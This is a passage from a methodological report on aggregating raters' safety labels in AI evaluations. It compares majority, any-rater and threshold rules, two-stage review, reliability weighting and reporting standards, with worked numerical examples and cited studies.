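Scores based on the most common label usually distinguish models best with many items and one or two raters per item, because a large panel hides the difference between the models. Suppose 80% of human raters would flag an item, and noise lowers Model B's probability of flagging it to 65%. A single vote from each model will sometimes show the difference, but with a hundred votes the most common label is almost certain to be "unsafe" for both. For a fixed number of ratings, a larger panel also means fewer items, so chance has more influence on the score. With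 2,500 ratings on the toxicity data, Model A scored higher in 86% of simulations when each of 2,500 items had one rater, but in only 23% when ten items had 250 raters each.

Scores that use the whole spread of opinion benefit from more raters. For every dataset, at least one scoring method revealed the difference with 1,000 ratings or fewer, but nearly always needed more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few.

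Some of these designs would be unwise for a safety test. With 80 raters per item, 500 ratings cover only six conversations, and with 240 raters, 250 ratings cover only one tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because the noise affects Model B on every item. A real model that fails only on questions about poisons could look safe in six conversations. A large panel made the significance test more sensitive but did not make the estimate more precise. For total variation on DICES, the narrowest confidence interval came from 7 raters per item, not 80.

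The advice to favor more items over more raters per item for majority-based scores doesn't always hold either. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* resamples real ratings instead of drawing them from a fitted distribution. With this method, accuracy on DICES required 5,000 ratings and worked best with 40 raters per item. Tracking which rater gave each rating weakened the evidence further, raising the p-value from 0.019 to 0.045. When the researchers reduced the noise in Model B to 20%, even 50,000 ratings were not enough. On the toxicity data, one rater per item was still best for accuracy.

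Both simulations test which model agrees better with human raters, so they apply most directly to choosing a model judge. An evaluator who wants to know which model gives fewer unsafe responses faces a different trade-off. With one rater per response, the choice of rule can't change the order of two models, but the evaluator can't see how often raters would have disagreed. In the example of Models A and B, one randomly chosen rater per response would find about 6% of A's responses and 10% of B's unsafe, and the evaluator couldn't tell from those ratings that a majority of three would reverse the order.

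## How should the rule be chosen and reported?

The best rule depends on what the evaluator will do with the labels. The next table suggests a rule for five common purposes.

| Purpose | Suggested rule | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding failures to fix | Any flag sends the response to a reviewer, who decides | A failure that nobody reviews stays in the model | All the raters overlook the same harm, or the reviewer has too much to read |
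| Deciding on release | A threshold fixed in advance, lower for severe harms | Some misses cost far more than others | The developer picks the threshold after seeing the votes |
| Comparing models | A majority of an odd number of raters, with the same panel for every model | A majority treats "safe" and "unsafe" alike | Another rule might reverse the order |
| Building reference labels for a model judge | A majority with adjudication of split responses, or the share of raters who flagged each response | Labels should not depend on which rater happened to give them | The judge learns the majority's blind spots |
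| Estimating harm to users | The mean flag rate among raters who resemble the users | It counts every objection, including those a majority would outvote | An objection is not the same as an injury |

No k-of-n rule suits the last purpose well. If one user in five would find a reply degrading, a majority of raters will nearly always call it safe. For harms that don't depend on opinion, such as a wrong drug dose, the evaluator needs expert labels or a rate corrected for the raters' errors.

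An estimate of harm to users must also account for how often they send each type of prompt. If a model's violation rate is 30% on adversarial prompts and 0.2% on ordinary ones, and one prompt in a thousand is adversarial, the overall rate is about 0.23%.

### Two-stage review

In a two-stage review, several raters judge every response, and if any of them flags it, an adjudicator settles the label. The any-rater rule determines how much the adjudicator reads, and the adjudicator's decisions determine the violation rate.

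Take the earlier example of 10,000 responses, 2% of them unsafe, and three independent raters who each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Suppose the adjudicator is an expert with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, whose errors are independent of the raters'.

| Procedure | Responses the expert reads | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three raters | 0 | 21 | 71 |
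| Expert alone | 10,000 | 10 | 98 |
| Expert reviews every response with a flag | 1,596 | 12 | 14 |
| Expert reviews only split responses | 1,493 | 6 | 15 |

Reviewing only split responses halves the misses because the expert no longer overrules three raters who were all correct. This works only if the raters' errors are independent. With the correlation of one third used earlier, 43% of unanimous flags would be false alarms, so the expert should read those responses too.

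Correlated errors also let more unsafe responses through the first stage. At the same correlation, all three raters would pass 11 of the 200 unsafe responses, compared with 2 if their errors were independent, and the expert would never see them. The expert can check a random sample of unflagged responses, but this only loosely limits how many unsafe ones could remain. If the expert checks 1,000 and finds them all safe, up to 0.3% of all unflagged responses could still be unsafe (with 95% confidence), or about 26 responses here.

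Evaluators should decide what triggers a review before rating begins, so that they can't review only the inconvenient cases. *KnowVis* (2026), a test of image generators, set its trigger in advance for three raters who scored image quality on five-point scales. Unanimous scores stood, a predefined rule combined scores that were one point apart, and larger gaps went to review. Only 12.81% of the rating items needed review. A safety evaluation that used the same trigger could leave important disagreements unreviewed, because scores one point apart can fall on opposite sides of the line between safe and unsafe, as they can in STAR.

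### Lower thresholds for worse harms

The cost formula implies that worse harms should require fewer flags. In the 2% example, if missing an insult is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, the majority rule is best. If missing working instructions for a weapon is 500 times as bad, one flag should be enough. An evaluator could set k = 2 for insults and k = 1 for weapons, and publish a separate violation rate for each.

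Severe harms are often rarer, however, and the rarer the harm, the higher the best k. If only 0.1% of responses contained working weapon instructions, the any-rater rule would be best only if a miss were at least 1,400 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were 500 times as bad, the majority rule would be best again. Two-stage review reduces this problem because a false alarm in the first stage adds only one reading.

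The evaluator should assign severity by the type of prompt or hazard before raters vote. If raters assigned it, a rater who mistook a crude joke for a death threat could both flag the response and lower the threshold for declaring it unsafe. These thresholds follow from the cost formula, not from experiments with real safety ratings.

### A majority for the label, any rater for the category

*Aegis2.0* decides whether a response is safe by a majority vote of three model judges, and lists every harm category that any of them named. If one judge reports violence, another reports a threat and the third reports no harm, the response is unsafe and belongs to both categories. With a separate majority vote on each category, it would belong to neither.

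Listing every category suits a dataset for training safety filters, because a filter usually has to give users a reason when it blocks something. But adding judges can raise the category counts and never lower them, as with an any-rater rate.

At least three annotators label each conversation as a whole. If most of them call it safe, the response counts as safe. If most call it unsafe, a majority vote of the model judges determines whether the response itself was harmful or only the user's message. A response therefore needs a majority of both annotators and model judges to count as unsafe, so the model judges cannot catch harm that most annotators missed.

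Annotators could also choose "Needs Caution" for ambiguous content. Developers who use the dataset can then decide whether their filter should block it.

### Keeping the votes

A single label doesn't show whether the vote was close. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) kept this information when they trained two small safety filters for Polish. More than 1,500 volunteers sorted 6,885 texts, including chatbot prompts and social media posts, into categories of harm. Each text received seven or eight ratings on average, and experts checked the controversial cases. The filters learned from soft labels, which record the share of volunteers who chose each category. If five of eight volunteers labelled a text as hate, training pulls the filter's estimate towards 0.625 instead of 1.

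Wróbel and colleagues needed yes-or-no labels to test the filters, so they counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of volunteers had chosen it. With eight volunteers this takes five votes, the same as a majority. With seven it also takes five, one more than a majority. The filters use a cut-off of 0.5, so a filter that matched the share of votes exactly would be marked wrong on a text with four votes out of seven.

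Moving a cut-off can change the results a lot. The first version of the smaller filter was too sensitive to texts about crime. Wróbel and colleagues attribute the second version's different results entirely to a corrected threshold. On real user prompts, the false-alarm rate fell from 1.20% to 0.63%. On a set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, the share the filter caught fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. Developers who keep the vote shares can choose a different cut-off for the human labels later without collecting new ratings.

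The team deliberately left out agreement statistics, arguing that such statistics assume a single correct label. This reason is weak because kappa compares raters with one another, not with a correct label.

Evidence also suggests that responses with more flags are riskier. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) collected responses to 5,000 prompts from each of five open-weight models. It tested all 20 possible three-judge panels from a pool of six small models, with each panel voting on every response. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the reference labels. On average, the share of responses that it labelled harmful rose with each extra flag, most sharply between one flag and two.

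Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could treat responses with no flags as low risk, log those with one, send those with two to a stronger reviewer, and apply the strictest measures to those with three. A yes-or-no label under the majority rule would group responses with no flags with those that have one, and responses with two flags with those that have three.

However, the same number of flags can mean a very different risk for different models. Among responses with two or three flags, the reference model classified a median of 52.5% as harmful across the 20 panels for GLM-4-9B-Chat, but only 8.6% for phi-4, which rarely gave harmful responses. Responses with fewer than two flags were not reliably safe either. With a typical panel, they included between 32% and 78% of all harmful responses, depending on the model under test.

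The reference labels are also one model's judgments. A second model gave the same label to 99 of 100 sampled responses, but both models labeled 91 of those safe, so the check covered few harmful responses.

### Weighting raters by reliability

The weighted votes described earlier require an estimate of each rater's sensitivity and specificity. The Dawid-Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, provides these estimates from the votes alone, without a set of known correct labels:

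1. Give each response a provisional label, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity by comparing their votes with the provisional labels.
3. Use these estimates, and the estimated share of unsafe responses, to calculate the probability that each response is unsafe.
4. Treat the probabilities as the new provisional labels, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

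Suppose the procedure ends with an estimate that 20% of responses are unsafe, so the odds before any votes are 0.25. Rater A has an estimated sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.98, while B and C each have 0.60 and 0.80. If A flags a response and the other two pass it, the odds that it is unsafe are

0.25 × (0.90/0.02) × (0.40/0.80)² = 2.8,

which is a probability of 74%. The majority rule would call this response safe. If B and C flag a response and A passes it, the odds are

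0.25 × (0.10/0.98) × (0.60/0.20)² = 0.23,

or a probability of 19%, although the majority rule would call it unsafe.

The model assumes that each response has one true label and that raters make mistakes independently. If B and C tend to make the same mistakes, their matching votes count as evidence against A, and the procedure may give A a low reliability estimate even when A is right. Each rater also has to judge many responses before the estimates become dependable. Including some responses with known labels would help evaluators notice both problems.

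Chen and colleagues give each model judge an equal vote in their experiments. As a next step, they propose weighting judges by reliability, since some are better at spotting explicit harm and others at borderline cases.

### What to report

A short reporting standard would have evaluators state:

- the number of raters per response, and who or what they were;
- the k behind the main violation rate, and whether they fixed it before seeing the votes;
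- how they treated ties, "unsure" votes and unusable answers;
- the number of responses at each flag count, from none to n;
- the any-rater, majority and unanimity rates;
- the uncertainty that comes from the choice of both responses and raters.

Readers need to know who or what the raters were because three copies of one model are not equivalent to three different judges. In an example from Chen and colleagues, three copies of Llama-3.1-8B all passed a story about girls humiliating a boy, while two of three different judges flagged it. But on responses from the two Qwen models under test, the three copies had a lower false-alarm rate than the typical mixed panel.

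In the same study, any answer the software could not read as a 0 or 1 counted as "safe", which can only lower the number of flags.

The next table applies the standard to an invented evaluation. Twelve trained raters form four fixed panels of three, and each panel judges 250 randomly assigned responses.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Responses and raters | 1,000 responses, three human raters each, 12 raters in total |
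| Rule for the main rate | k = 2, fixed before rating began |
| Ties | Impossible, because every response has three usable votes |
| "Unsure" votes | 60 of 3,000, not counted as flags; counting them would raise the majority rate to 9.4% |
| Responses with 0, 1, 2 and 3 flags | 820, 100, 50 and 30 |
| Any-rater rate | 18.0% |
| Majority rate | 8.0% |
| Unanimity rate | 3.0% |
| Mean flag rate | 9.7% |
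| 95% interval for the majority rate, responses only | 6.3% to 9.7% |
| 95% interval for the majority rate, responses and raters | 3.0% to 13.0% |

The narrower interval treats the 1,000 responses as the only source of random variation. The wider one also reflects differences between panels, whose majority rates were 4.8%, 6.4%, 8.8% and 12.0%. The standard deviation of these four rates is 3.1 points, so their average has a standard error of 1.6 points. With only four panels, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors, or 5.0 points, in each direction. Giving the same 12 raters more responses would narrow the wider interval only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few panels.

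Suppose the developer has promised to release the model only if fewer than 5% of its responses are unsafe. The model passes under the unanimity rule and fails under the other two, so a developer who chose the rule after seeing the votes could choose the outcome. The failure under the majority rule is uncertain, because only the narrower of the two intervals excludes 5%.

### What existing guidance covers

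Published guidance covers parts of this list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers who use human graders should describe the graders and the grading process, and report how far the graders agreed. Developers who use a model as the grader should state whether they compared it with human graders or other automated ones. Developers should also report uncertainty measures and the number of test runs. The standard's summary checklist has no separate item for the rule that combines several graders' verdicts, although a full description of the grading process would include it.

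Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design, run and report safety tests. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. The patch study by Han and Takahashi showed that the size of such an improvement can depend heavily on the voting rule.

The recommendation closest to a voting rule applies to turns in a conversation rather than to raters. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic fails a model if it responds inappropriately at any point in a simulated conversation. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists the company's three priorities for developers: defining what to measure before testing, validating AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. Neither article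 mentions a rule for combining several raters' votes, though the recommendations themselves may include one.

Validating an AI grader against several people requires a rule for combining their labels whenever they disagree. Suppose the grader in the invented evaluation flagged exactly the 80 responses that most human raters flagged. It would score perfectly against the majority labels. But it would miss 100 of the 180 responses that are unsafe under the any-rater rule, and 50 of its 80 flags would be false alarms under the unanimity rule.

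Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a $5 million research grant programme, deals more directly with disagreement between raters. Anthropic lists common flaws in evaluations, including failing to measure or share agreement between raters and using grading criteria that are too crude for borderline cases. It also looks for results at several levels of severity. If readers also had the flag counts, they could apply a different threshold to each level. Anthropic does not explain how to turn a split vote into a label.

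Many papers omit even the number of raters. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined how researchers report human evaluations of long texts written by language models, a field that extends well beyond safety. Only 77% of the papers stated the number of raters, and about half of those with more than one rater reported how much the raters agreed.
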